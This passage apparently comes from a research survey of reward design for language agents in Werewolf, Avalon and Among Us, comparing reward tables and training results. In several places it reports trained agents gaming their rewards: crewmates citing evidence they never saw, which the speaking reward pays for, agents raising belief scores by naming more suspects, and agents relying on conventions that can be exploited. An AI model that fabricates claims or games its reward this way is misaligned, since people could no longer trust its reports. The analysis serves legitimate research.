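*RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021), the oldest system, predates language agents. It used PPO to train villagers in a version of Werewolf without a Seer or other special roles. Players could only send each other signals, such as a single bit, whose meaning they had to develop during training. The werewolves followed simple scripts. Against three werewolves who picked their targets at random, six trained villagers won 4.4% of games without signals, barely more than the 3.1% expected from random play. They won 19% with one bit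 and 45% with nine. The results are mainly of historical interest, but RLupus has one reward that later systems reversed and another that they dropped.

The strategic language agents of Xu and colleagues use a small policy to pick among a language model's proposals. The policy first learned to imitate the play of prompted language models, then trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. In each seven-player training game, the current policy played four seats, and its older versions or language models with a fixed style, such as "aggressive accuser", played the other three. Against copies of itself, the trained agent won 30% of its games on the village side and 70% as a Werewolf. A version in which the language model chose among its own proposals won 23% and 61% against the same opponents. At a table with six people, the trained agent won 52% of its games, the same share as a human player in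 that seat.

Wu and colleagues' strategic network, the Thinker, plays a nine-player game with three Werewolves, three Villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Hunter. The Werewolves win once all the Villagers or all the special roles are out. During reinforcement learning, some games replayed human records, so the Thinker kept imitating people while it learned from reward. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 games for each of several mixes of models. In one mix, GPT-3.5 won 47.4% of its games with the Thinker and 36.7% without it. In another, GPT-4 won 41.1% with the Thinker and 37.9% without it.

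*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* introduced Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO). An 8-billion-parameter language model plays 1,000 games against itself, and a program sorts its statements into a few clusters, such as false claims to be the Seer. This turns free conversation into a short list of moves. The program can then search for a good strategy with counterfactual regret minimization, a method used in poker that makes a player choose a move more often if it would have done better in the past. Further training makes the language model favour statements that fit this strategy, and the cycle repeats.

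Over three cycles, LSPO's win rate against its own final version rose from 54% to 73% as the Werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the village. Xu and colleagues' older agent did almost as well against the same opponent, winning 69% of games as the Werewolves and 25% as the village.

### The rewards side by side

The table lists the rewards for game events. The Thinker also has rewards for speech and disguise, which the table and the calculations below leave out.

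| Event | RLupus (history) | Strategic language agents | Thinker | LSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | ±25 | ±100 | village ±2, Werewolves ±4 | ±300 |
| Another day | −1 for everyone | none | +1 if alive | +5 if alive |
| Own death | −5 | none | none | −10 if exiled |
| Villager votes for a Werewolf | none | +1, Werewolves −1 | +2 | +20 |
| Villager votes for a good player | none | −1, Werewolves +1 | −2 | −20 |
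| Vote for someone who isn't killed | a penalty of unstated size | none | none | none |
| Exile of a Werewolf | none | Werewolves −5, village −5 (probably a misprint for +5) | none | village +5, other Werewolf −5 |
| Exile of a good player | none | Werewolves +5, village −5 | none | Werewolves +5, village −5 |
| Werewolves kill someone at night | none beyond own death | Werewolves +5, village −5 | none | none |
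| Seer finds a Werewolf | no Seer | Seer +2, Werewolves −2 | none | none |
| Doctor saves someone | no Doctor | Doctor +5, Werewolves −5 | no Doctor | none |
| Witch poisons or Hunter shoots | no such roles | no such roles | Werewolf +2, good player −4 | no such roles |

The printed reward of −5 for exiling a Werewolf would give the village a reason to exile nobody, since exiling one of its own also earns −5.

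The size of the win reward matters most. Suppose a villager casts three correct votes and lives to see three new days, but the village loses. Under the Thinker's rewards, the villager gets −2 for the loss, 6 for the votes and 3 for the days, a total of 7. A villager who is killed on the first night but whose village wins gets only 2. Under LSPO's rewards, the first villager gets −300 + 60 + 15 = −225 and the second gets 300. LSPO's rewards for exiles would change these totals by a few points.

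Another way to compare the systems is to divide each reward by the difference between a win and a loss:

| | Win instead of loss | Correct instead of wrong vote | One more day alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLupus | 50 | no reward | −1 (−2%) |
| Strategic language agents | 200 | 2 (1%) | no reward |
| Thinker, village side | 4 | 4 (100%) | 1 (25%) |
| Thinker, Werewolves | 8 | no reward | 1 (12.5%) |
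| LSPO, village side | 600 | 40 (6.7%) | 5 (0.8%) |

The percentages show how far an agent's chance of winning could fall before the other reward no longer made up for it. In LSPO, a villager increases its expected total reward by changing a wrong vote to a correct one as long as this lowers the village's chance of winning by less than 6.7 percentage points. In the Thinker, changing a wrong vote to a correct one adds as much reward as changing a certain loss to a certain win.

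This changes which choice earns more in the earlier example, where a villager can win at once by sharing its evidence, or keep quiet and cast three correct votes with a 40% chance of winning. Under the Thinker's rewards, speaking up earns 5 points and waiting earns 8.6 on average, while under LSPO's, speaking up earns 325 and waiting earns 15.

The Thinker evidently helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 win more games despite its large side rewards. Correct votes usually help the village, and the Thinker also kept imitating people, who presumably played to win.

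### Votes

A vote reward encourages accurate voting, but it can also encourage abstaining. In the seven-player games, the penalty for a wrong vote equals the reward for a correct one. Xu and colleagues neither reward nor penalise abstaining, and LSPO's list of rewards doesn't mention it. If abstaining gives no reward, a villager's expected reward from voting is positive only when the villager is more than 50% sure that the target is a Werewolf.

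On the first day, after a night kill, a Villager without evidence faces five other players, two of them Werewolves. A random vote is correct 40% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.2 points in Xu and colleagues' system and 4 points in LSPO. Taken alone, the vote reward therefore favors waiting for better evidence before voting. But if every villager waits, the two Werewolves can decide the exile.

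Xu and colleagues looked at voting when two players claim to be the Seer. The language model alone abstained with 69% probability. The trained agent abstained much less and learned to vote for the Werewolf pretending to be the Seer. The vote reward would encourage this because one of the two claimants must be a Werewolf. A guess between them is right at least half the time, and any further evidence makes voting better than abstaining. The win reward also encourages voting, because abstaining makes it easier for the Werewolves to get the real Seer exiled. We can't tell from this result which reward the agent responded to.

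An individual vote reward also does not depend on whether anyone else votes for the same player. Suppose a villager thinks player A is a Werewolf with 60% probability and player B with 55%, while the other villagers need one more vote to exile B. The expected vote reward is higher for a lone vote for A, although only a vote for B can lead to an exile. The difference is 0.2 points in the Thinker, worth as much as 5 percentage points of winning chance, and 2 points in LSPO, worth about 0.3 percentage points. In He and colleagues' experiment, the villagers learned to vote together without a vote reward.

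In RLupus, by contrast, a player loses points for voting for someone who then isn't killed. Brandizzi and colleagues wanted to encourage cooperation, but the penalty depends on how the other players vote, not on the target's role, so it favours following the majority even when werewolves lead it. In one of the scripts, all three werewolves vote for the same villager, and another villager who expects this can avoid the penalty by joining them.

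Brandizzi and colleagues' measurements don't show whether villagers learned to follow the majority. Against werewolves who picked targets at random, the average agreement between votes was about 47% both without signals and with nine-bit signals, although the villagers' win rate rose tenfold. The agreement figure seems to include the werewolves' votes and to combine day and night votes, so it could hide a change among the villagers.

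Wu and colleagues' results show that Villagers can win more often even as their vote scores fall. The Behavior Score, a measure from Werewolf competitions, gives a Villager half a point for each vote against a Werewolf and subtracts half a point for each vote against a good player. In the mix with GPT-4, Villagers won 20.3% of games without the Thinker and 22.5% with it, but their average score fell from about 0 to −0.09. Wu and colleagues describe GPT-4 on its own as cautious about voting, and a cautious player can avoid bad scores without helping the village much. However, the difference in wins is small, and in another mix the Thinker lowered both the score and, very slightly, the Villagers' win rate.

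### Survival and death

A reward for each day alive gives every player a reason to avoid attention, which is a particular problem for the Seer. Suppose announcing what it has learned shortens the Seer's life by two days on average. Under the Thinker's survival reward, the announcement increases the Seer's expected reward only if it raises the village's chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points under LSPO's. Wu and colleagues partly offset the incentive to stay quiet by also rewarding the Seer for speaking up.

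Trained Seers sometimes hide their role, but not necessarily because of a survival reward. In an example from Xu and colleagues, who don't reward survival, the Seer stays hidden because it has no important information to share. LSPO does reward survival, and in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* its Seer learned to conceal its role while steering the discussion to protect players it had checked. But it also learned to accuse Werewolves directly and to ask all the Villagers to vote for one suspect. A living Seer can collect more information, so an agent rewarded only for winning also has a reason to hide at some times and speak at others.

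When Wu and colleagues let the weight on imitating people fall to zero during training, the Thinker's Werewolves completely stopped claiming to be the Seer, even though the disguise reward is highest for being taken for the Seer. They explain that this bluff is hard to learn and that posing as a Villager is easier, so they kept a small weight on imitation. The survival reward may also have discouraged the bluff, since the real Seer is likely to accuse a false one, but they didn't test this.

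Survival rewards can also discourage players from dying for their team. Wu and colleagues list two sacrifices that are standard among experienced players. A Villager may pretend to be the Seer so that the Werewolves attack the wrong player, and a Werewolf may accuse a teammate to gain the village's trust. In their records of human games, Werewolves voted for teammates 15.7% of the time. In 17.3% of cases, a Werewolf left the game by revealing itself, which immediately ends the day's discussion.

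How strongly the rewards discourage such moves again depends on their size relative to the difference between the win and loss rewards. In the Thinker, a Villager who gives up two days of survival by posing as the Seer loses 2 points, half of that difference. A Werewolf who reveals itself two days before it would otherwise have died also loses 2 points, a quarter of the difference for its role. In LSPO, an exiled Werewolf loses 10 points and its partner loses 5, small amounts compared with the 600-point difference between a win and a loss.

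Small penalties of this kind didn't rule out sacrificing a partner in Xu and colleagues' system. Each Werewolf loses 5 points when the village exiles one of them, so a Werewolf should sacrifice its partner if doing so raises the team's chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points. In one example, a trained Werewolf votes for its partner, whom the Seer has already accused, because defending the partner would look suspicious. This single example doesn't show how often the agent makes that choice.

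The Thinker's Werewolves seem to have been less flexible. People who played with them often found them suspicious because they tended to act as a group, for instance by all voting for the same player. This could mean that they avoided turning on each other. The survival reward is an unlikely cause, though, because each player's reward depends only on its own survival, not a teammate's.

In contrast to the later systems, RLupus takes a point from every player at the end of each day, which Brandizzi and colleagues intended to make agents win quickly. The penalty is too small to make a quick loss attractive. A loss after one day scores −26, while a win after three days scores 22, before any penalty for dying. As the villagers improved, their games lengthened from an average of 1.55 days without signals to 1.9 with nine bits. The village can't win a nine-player game until it has executed three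 werewolves, but it can lose much sooner.

Brandizzi and colleagues added the 5-point penalty for dying to limit how often villagers voted for themselves. The rate of self-votes was 8.6% without signals and 6.7% with nine bits. The penalty applied in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

### Night actions

The clearest change in night behaviour was the Doctor's in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The probability that the Doctor protected itself on the first night was 62% for the language model alone and 94% for the trained agent.

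The reward for saving a player should teach the Doctor to protect itself. If the Werewolves choose at random among the five players on the village side, they attack the Doctor 20% of the time. If the Doctor protects someone else at random, it saves the victim only 13% of the time, because it may pick a Werewolf. With 5 points for a save, protecting itself earns 1 point on average and protecting another player earns 0.67. But self-protection also helps the village win, because it never wastes the action on a Werewolf, so the agent might have learned it without any reward for saves.

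The same is true of the Werewolves' first kill. The language model alone chose player 0 clearly more often than the other players, so a Doctor could have learned to protect that player every time. The trained Werewolves chose almost uniformly among the possible victims. An unpredictable choice is more likely to result in a successful kill, which raises both the expected kill reward and the chance of winning.

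The two goals can diverge later in the game, because the kill reward is the same for every victim. Suppose the Werewolves think there is a 60% chance that the Doctor is protecting the Seer and a 10% chance that it is protecting a certain Villager. A kill earns them 5 points and a save by the Doctor loses them 5. Attacking the Seer therefore loses 1 point on average, while attacking the Villager gains 4. The Seer may still be the better target, since its death could help the Werewolves far more. With these rewards, attacking the Seer is worthwhile if it raises their chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points compared with attacking the Villager. With a smaller win reward, they might attack the Villager instead.

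The Seer gets 2 points for finding a Werewolf, whether or not it tells anyone. On the first night, every choice has the same one-in-three chance of success, so the reward only adds noise. Later, the reward favours checking the most suspicious player, but checking someone whom others already trust, such as a player who is leading the vote, would sometimes help the village more. Xu and colleagues don't report how the reward affected the Seer's choices.

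Wu and colleagues' rewards for the Witch and the Hunter encourage caution. Killing a Werewolf earns 2 points and killing a good player loses 4, so using the poison or the gun has a positive expected reward only when the player is more than two-thirds sure that the target is a Werewolf. This caution makes sense because a mistaken kill deprives the village of a player. But a player who waits for certainty may die or lose the game without using its ability, and the rewards don't penalise that directly.

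With the Thinker, the Witch's Behavior Score rose from −0.51 to −0.14 for GPT-3.5 and from −0.25 to −0.10 for GPT-4. The Witch gains 1 point for poisoning a Werewolf, loses 1 for poisoning a good player, and gains or loses half a point for each vote. The improvement suggests better decisions, though either better deduction or greater caution could have produced it. Wu and colleagues also based their training rewards on the Behavior Score, so some improvement was expected. The Witch's win rate, a more independent test, also rose, from 23.1% to 41.0% with GPT-3.5 and from 18.6% to 23.2% with GPT-4.

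### Removing a reward

None of these four papers removed the rewards one at a time to see which behaviour each causes. Xu and colleagues removed parts of their agent, such as the trained policy, but left the reward unchanged. The LSPO experiments tested the system without its fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues compared the Thinker with other designs. The links between rewards and behaviour above are therefore mostly inferences, even where the behaviour is well documented.

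In *DVM*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025) removed one reward from a Werewolf agent. Their nine-player game has the same roles as the Thinker's game. One language model guesses the other players' roles, a separate network called the Decider chooses actions, and another language model writes the speeches. The Decider learned first from human games and then through PPO. It receives single-step rewards, which the paper doesn't list, and a "decision chain reward" for all its decisions during the game.

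To calculate the chain reward, the researchers used the human games that Wu and colleagues had collected. They worked out how often players won after making a particular sequence of decisions. If that win rate is WR, the agent receives

cr = α(WR − 0.5),

where α sets the size of the reward. A sequence that won 60% of its human games earns 0.1α, and one that won 35% costs 0.15α, whether the agent wins or loses the current game.

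This protects good decisions from bad luck, but the human win rate is an imperfect guide to quality because some decisions are possible only when the game is already going well. For example, a Hunter who gets to shoot a known Werewolf may owe that chance to a Seer who found the Werewolf earlier, so the sequence would have a high win rate partly because of the Seer. The formula as printed also adds the chain reward at every step, so a longer game would count the same value more times. This could encourage an agent with a good sequence to prolong the game, although the experiments don't test for it.

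Zhang, Lan and colleagues tested the agent against the Thinker with and without the chain reward:

| Role played | With chain reward | Without chain reward |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 66.6% | 63.6% |
| Villager | 63.3% | 56.6% |
| Other roles | 53.3% | 50.0% |

All three differences favour the chain reward, but they are too small to show that it helps. If the researchers played 30 games per setting, as in their main comparison, each difference is only one or two games. With 30 games per setting, chance alone often produces differences of ten percentage points.

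They also changed the chain reward to make the agent aim for a chosen win rate, which could let a game offer weaker or stronger opponents. The new reward depends on the squared difference between the target and the human win rate of the agent's sequence:

d = (target − WR)².

A sequence is meant to earn a positive reward if its win rate is within a tolerance ε of the target. With a target of 50% and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a sequence with a 55% win rate earns a reward and one with a 95% win rate gets a penalty.

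The printed formula doesn't quite match the researchers' description. It multiplies two terms that are both negative when d lies between ε² and ε, so their product is positive. With ε = 0.1, a sequence that misses the target by 20 percentage points would still earn a small reward, and the penalty would begin only at about 32 points. This may be a misprint, or the agent may have trained with a looser target than intended.

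When DVM played on the village side against the Thinker, its win rate rose with the target win rate but didn't match it. Other agents, which received the target only in their prompts, hardly changed their win rates. DVM came closer to low targets than to high ones. It can reach a low target by choosing decisions that human players tended to lose with, but a higher target can't make it play beyond its ability.

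## What do rewards for correct beliefs about hidden roles teach?

A vote against a Werewolf can come from good deduction, a lucky guess or a decision to follow the others. A belief reward scores the deduction more directly. At chosen moments, the training program prompts the agent to name the players it suspects or to identify a player's role, then compares the answer, which the other players never see, with the true roles.

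### How the program scores a belief

In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the agent writes its belief in a fixed format alongside its speech or move. If the question is about one player's role, the right role scores 1 and any other scores 0. If the question asks for a set of players, such as all the Werewolves, the program calculates an F1 score from two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the named players who really are Werewolves. Recall (R) is the share of the Werewolves whom the agent named. The score is

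F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a game has three Werewolves, and the agent names two players, one of whom is a Werewolf. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is (2 × 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4. Naming all three Werewolves and nobody else scores 1.

The belief reward for a whole game is the average score:

R_read = (1/|E|) Σ m(b, z).

Here E is the set of moments when the program queries the agent, b is the agent's answer, z is the truth, and m is either F1 score or exact match.

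Since the answer doesn't affect the game, the agent never has to choose between a good answer and a good move. This is an advantage over a vote reward, which can lead Merlin to expose itself by voting too well. But if the prompt doesn't fix the number of names, an agent can raise its F1 score by listing more suspects, without inferring roles any better. In a seven-player game with two Werewolves, a Villager without any evidence gets an average F1 score of 1/3 for naming two of the other six players at random, and 1/2 for naming all six.

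### What belief training improved

Zhang and colleagues first trained models that only read part of a game's transcript and answered questions about it. In Avalon, the models labelled each player good or evil. In Werewolf, they named the Werewolves. The table gives their approximate scores early and late in training:

| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
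| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | placeholder | 0.29 to 0.38 |

All the completed runs improved, a much clearer result than the same researchers got from rewarding only wins. In five-player Avalon, with three good players and two evil ones, an agent can be right 60% of the time without reading the transcript, by calling everyone good. If the games had five players, the models began at about that level and most ended about ten points above it.

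The DeepSeek curve for Avalon is a placeholder because the first runs went wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that under their shaped reward, an agent could improve its recall of evil players at the expense of accuracy on good ones. They switched to plain accuracy, but the new run hadn't finished. They don't give the formula of the shaped reward, but suppose, for example, that finding an evil player earned 2 points and recognising a good one earned 1. In a game with two evil and three good players, an agent without evidence would get 4 points for calling everyone evil and only 3 for calling everyone good. In a real game, an agent that habitually called everyone evil would reject safe quest teams.

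The most informative results come from one Qwen2.5-7B run, which Zhang and colleagues divided by the stage of the game:

| Stage | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, first quest | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, second quest | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, third quest | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

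Before training, the model's answers got worse as the game went on, although it had more evidence. After training, they were better on later days than on the first. A better answer format or a habit of naming more suspects would probably have helped at every stage, so this suggests that the model learned to use votes, claims and quest results. However, only games still undecided reach a third day, and these may differ from the rest, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

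Zhang and colleagues also repeated the Werewolf training with four random seeds. Between the first 20 and last 20 updates, the reward rose by 20.2, 17.4, 35.7 and 14.8 percentage points. The answers didn't get systematically longer, so length doesn't explain the increase. The improvement is repeatable, but its size varies so much between runs that the differences between models in the first table are weak evidence of which model learns best.

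For an agent that also plays, the rising scores on later days could create the same incentive to delay as a fixed vote reward. With the trained model's Werewolf scores, a one-day game gives a belief reward of 0.53, while a three-day game gives an average of 0.65. The incentive would be stronger if the program added the scores instead of averaging them, since the three-day game would then give 1.96. This follows from the formula, but no experiment has tested whether agents learn to delay for this reason.

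### Learning to listen and speak in Among Us

The most direct test of belief training in a game with live discussion is *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents on a text version of the video game Among Us, a game related to Werewolf and Avalon. Four crewmates move around a small grid of rooms and complete tasks, while one imposter tries to kill them. A crewmate working on a task can't see what happens in the room. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss it in two short messages each, then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting the imposter, and the imposter wins once only one crewmate is left.

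Before the discussion and after each message, the program prompts every living crewmate for whom it would vote for if it had to vote immediately. The program reads the probability that the language model gives to each name, without needing a written answer. It treats these probabilities as the crewmate's beliefs and uses them in two ways.

The first is a listening loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

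L = −log π(q | τ).

Here q is the true imposter, τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far, and π(q | τ) is the probability the crewmate gives to q. The loss is 1.39 when this probability is 0.25, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0.11 when it is 0.9.

The listening loss differs from an ordinary belief reward in two ways. A reward can make a correct answer more likely only after the agent has produced it, whereas the listening loss raises the probability of the correct answer directly, even if the agent would hardly ever have given it. The loss also encourages the agent to report its uncertainty accurately. If the evidence gives one suspect a 70% chance of being the imposter, a crewmate minimises its average loss by giving that suspect a probability of 0.7. A reward for naming the right player would favour always naming that suspect, with no sign of doubt.

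The second use is a speaking reward. The program adds up the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true imposter, and the speaker receives the change in this sum after their message. Suppose three living crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. After one of them speaks, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The sum has risen from 1.0 to 1.5, so the speaker earns 0.5. Imposters get the opposite reward, so they gain by making the crewmates' beliefs less accurate.

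The speaking reward is the change in a score, as in potential-based shaping, but the changes don't cancel for each player because a crewmate receives only those that follow its own messages. The score of the same position also changes during training, because the beliefs come from models that are still learning.

Sarkar and colleagues then compared different combinations of these signals. They trained each version three times, always using a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the tests, the imposter and one crewmate were fixed models that had only listening training.

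- Without training, the model won less than 20% of games, as did a version with 7 billion parameters.
- Reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for winning and for completing tasks, raised the win rate well above that of either untrained model.
- Adding the listening loss produced another large increase.
- Adding the speaking reward as well raised the win rate slightly further, to about twice that of reinforcement learning alone.

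The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone won more games without becoming good at finding the imposter. Even when Sarkar and colleagues started from a model that already had listening training, it soon lost this skill and voted for every player with equal probability. This is probably because crewmates can also win by completing tasks, so an agent can get better at the game while its votes become useless. Listening training alone raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's beliefs from 20% to 62%, but the model didn't learn which actions help a crewmate win.

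The speaking reward had only a small effect. Crewmates trained with only the listening loss already shared their suspicions in discussion, and their teammates could use that information. Better listening therefore made ordinary speech more useful.

### What carries over to Werewolf

Like Werewolf, Among Us has a hidden enemy whom the other players must find through discussion and vote out. A Werewolf program also stores the true roles, so the listening loss and the speaking reward could work there almost unchanged.

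Two differences between the games affect how far the Among Us results carry over to Werewolf. A village can't win Werewolf by completing tasks, and voting at random would usually lose the game, so an outcome reward should give agents a stronger reason to keep their ability to find the enemy. The advantage of belief training over reinforcement learning alone might then be smaller. But Among Us players can see who leaves a room and sometimes witness a murder, so they have direct evidence for their beliefs. Werewolf players depend much more on claims that others can't check, so learning to listen may be harder there. Nobody has run the same comparison in Werewolf.

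Some of the failures in Sarkar and colleagues' training could easily occur in Werewolf too. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped talking, so only the imposter spoke and everyone voted for the speaker. In other runs, they all waited in the starting room and voted out whoever left. These crewmates identified the imposter correctly and won almost every game, but only because they shared a convention that an imposter could easily learn to avoid. An accurate belief therefore doesn't always come from good deduction. The researchers solved the problem by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others couldn't rely on a shared convention.

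The crewmates also invented evidence. They often accused the real imposter but cited something they hadn't seen. The speaking reward depends only on whether the others' beliefs move towards the truth, so a false report that convinces them earns as much as a true one. Sarkar and colleagues note that small models may also be bad at recalling what they saw.

Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, and imposters exploited this by making accusations. Even so, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% over several rounds of the two sides training against each other.

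### Does a correct belief lead to the right action?

A belief reward scores what the agent writes about the other players, not what it does next, so an agent could be rewarded for listing the right Werewolves and then vote for someone else. Voting against its stated beliefs is sometimes good play. A villager may join the others against its second suspect because its first has no chance of being exiled, and Merlin may approve a bad team to stay hidden. But the agent may also fail to use what it has written.

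Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the link between beliefs and decisions on recorded Werewolf games between leading language models. They gave a model the transcript as one of the non-werewolf players would see it and asked about a particular player in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for the probability that this player was the werewolf. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out if this were the last round, or whether to accept a bet. They then estimated the model's underlying degree of belief, a single number, from the probability answers and tried to predict its decisions from that number.

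For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time across Werewolf, medical screening and forecasts of social science experiments, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less consistent. Their decisions tended to follow their beliefs, but only loosely.

This is reassuring for the strongest models, but less so for the small ones in the belief-training experiments. Consistency is also easier in this test than in a real game, because the models answered separate questions about finished games, with no teammates to coordinate with and no need to hide what they knew. Smolin and Wilder didn't train the models, so their results don't show whether a belief reward strengthens the link.

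*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies training, though not in hidden-role games. Its agents solve visual puzzles, such as finding an object under one of several cups, and do tasks in a simulated kitchen. They work alone, so no other player talks or lies to them. Before each action, the agent lists the answers it still considers possible, for example "Possible: cups 2, 4". It can then look for more evidence or give a final answer.

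When the evidence was insufficient and an untrained model had just listed several possible answers, it still gave a final answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. A Werewolf agent that did the same would name three suspects and then push to exile one of them as if it were certain.

To test whether rewarding the belief would help, the researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model in several ways. The belief reward compared the model's list with the answers still consistent with the evidence. The action reward compared the model's next step with that of a teacher program that computed exactly what the evidence showed. It also penalised answers given too early, even when they happened to be right. The table gives the share of tasks solved. Training used only games from the first column.

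| Reward | Puzzles and games | New visual puzzles | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Belief only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

Rewarding the belief alone didn't help on the first set of tasks and made the model worse on the other two sets. The model learned to act on its beliefs when trained with the action reward, which was also the basis of the researchers' main method. Across the three models trained with that method, agents answered too early on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns when they had doubts.

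On the first set of tasks, the model's list matched the evidence on 57% of turns when it trained with both the belief and action rewards, compared with 39% with the action reward alone. But the belief reward also made the model rely too heavily on its list. When it listed only one answer although the evidence still allowed several, it gave that answer 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the belief reward. So a belief reward can make beliefs more accurate overall while making the remaining mistakes more harmful.

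Belief rewards may still be useful. Sin and colleagues also tested a method closer to the one used in hidden-role games. The agent received rewards for solving the task and for its stated beliefs, which a second language model compared with the agent's latest observation and the hidden truth. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, this raised the success rate by 7.9 percentage points over the untrained models, while rewarding only task success lowered it by 5.1. Part of the difference may come from writing down beliefs, which by itself raised the untrained models' success rate by 3.8 points. The agents still gave 56% to 83% of their answers too early.

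The true roles are a poor standard for judging an uncertain player's beliefs, because a lucky guess can score as well as a justified belief. Suppose a villager has two equally likely suspects, only one of whom is a Werewolf. With an exact-match score, confidently naming one of them earns the full reward half the time, although the evidence doesn't support that confidence. F1 is better in this case, because naming both suspects always earns 0.67, while naming one earns 0.5 on average. Scoring beliefs against the evidence would avoid rewarding luck, but the program would have to calculate what the evidence implies. It can do this for some evidence in Avalon. A Servant in a five-player game starts with six possible pairs of evil players. If a quest with the Servant and two others fails, the two players who stayed behind can't be the evil pair, so five pairs remain. The program can't use the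 rules in this way to calculate how likely a Werewolf is to make a particular accusation.

There is some evidence from Werewolf itself that stating beliefs can help an agent play. Zhang and colleagues asked untrained models on the village side to keep an explicit record of whom they suspected. The village's win rate rose for all five models:

| Model | No belief record | With belief record |
|---|---|---|
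| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% |

The paper doesn't give the number of games. If there were 100 per setting, chance could easily explain any one of these differences, but it would be less likely to explain all five going in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often a trained agent voted for a player on its own list of suspects. The people who rated the agents' games considered whether votes fitted the agents' private reasoning, but only as part of broader scores. The game records contain both the lists and the votes, so researchers could measure this directly. They would need to separate cases where an agent voted against its beliefs for a tactical reason from cases where it ignored them.

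## How can a single utterance be rewarded?

A belief reward trains an agent to work out who is lying, but the other players never see its answer. To win, the agent also has to say something that changes how they act. A speech is harder to score than a belief because the program has no correct speech to compare it with. Researchers have scored speeches by the claims they contain, the result of the game, the votes against the speaker, and the listeners' reactions.

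### Points for particular claims

The simplest method gives a fixed number of points for certain claims. For example, a player in Werewolf might say, "Player 4 is a Werewolf, and I'm voting for them today." The program has access to the roles, so it could give the player 2 points if player 4 is a Werewolf. After the vote, it could add 1 point if the player voted as announced. The Thinker, the strategic network in Wu and colleagues' system, trains with fixed rewards of this kind.

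Applying such a rule requires identifying the claims in a speech. Wu and colleagues can take these from the Thinker's table, which has a row for each of the nine players and a column for each attribute, such as role or past actions. Each cell is a separate choice, and PPO trains it the same way as a vote or a night action. In the example, writing "Werewolf" in player 4's row is one such choice.

The filter that checks the finished speech requires speakers' claims about themselves to match the table exactly, while claims about others only have to agree with it. The language model may still add claims that the table doesn't mention, so rewards for the table don't cover everything the other players hear.

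Awarding points for naming Werewolves encourages specific accusations, including useless ones. If the Seer has already exposed player 4, a Villager who repeats the accusation earns the same 2 points. The program also needs a penalty for wrong names. In a nine-player game with three Werewolves, a Villager who accuses one of the other eight players at random is right 37.5% of the time. This guess earns an average of 0.75 points without a penalty, but loses an average of 0.5 points if wrong names are penalised by 2 points.

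A reward for voting as announced can discourage early speakers from changing their minds when they hear better evidence later. The Thinker gains 2 points for a vote against a Werewolf and loses 2 for a vote against a good player. If it also gained 1 point for voting as announced, switching from player A to player B would raise its expected reward only if B were more than 25 percentage points more likely than A to be a Werewolf. The extra point also wouldn't ensure honesty, because a Werewolf could earn it by announcing a vote against a Villager and then casting it.

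### Choosing a tactic

Jin and colleagues' system for One Night Werewolf trains a policy to choose a tactic for a speech. The six tactics are giving evidence, accusing someone, and defending someone, each done either honestly or deceptively. A speech is honest if it fits what the speaker knows or believes, so an honest statement can be false, for example when a player's card has changed during the night without the player noticing.

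In one example, a player starts as the Robber, takes another player's card and becomes the Seer. The policy chooses "Deceptive Evidence", and a language model must then write a speech that uses this tactic. A suitable line would be, "I'm a Villager, so I did nothing last night." Since this player is on the village side, the example shows that the policy can choose deception for either team.

Jin and colleagues use an outcome reward rather than rewarding the speech itself. The policy receives the result of the game at the last step and zero at every earlier step. To apply this reward to single speeches, they learn an estimate, Q(*s*, *z*), of the result a player can expect after using tactic *z* in position *s*. The position includes the discussion so far and the player's beliefs about the roles.

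Training passes information about the result back to earlier speeches. Suppose a speech leads to a position where the best tactic has an estimated value of 0.4. Without discounting, training moves the estimate for that speech towards 0.4, even though the game hasn't ended. After many updates, a tactic's estimate reflects the results that tended to follow it.

Live games with language models were too slow for this training, so the researchers used records of games that GPT-4 had played. Such records may contain few examples of a tactic in a particular position. The estimate for that tactic could then be far too high, with no new games to correct it. Jin and colleagues therefore used Conservative Q-Learning, which minimises

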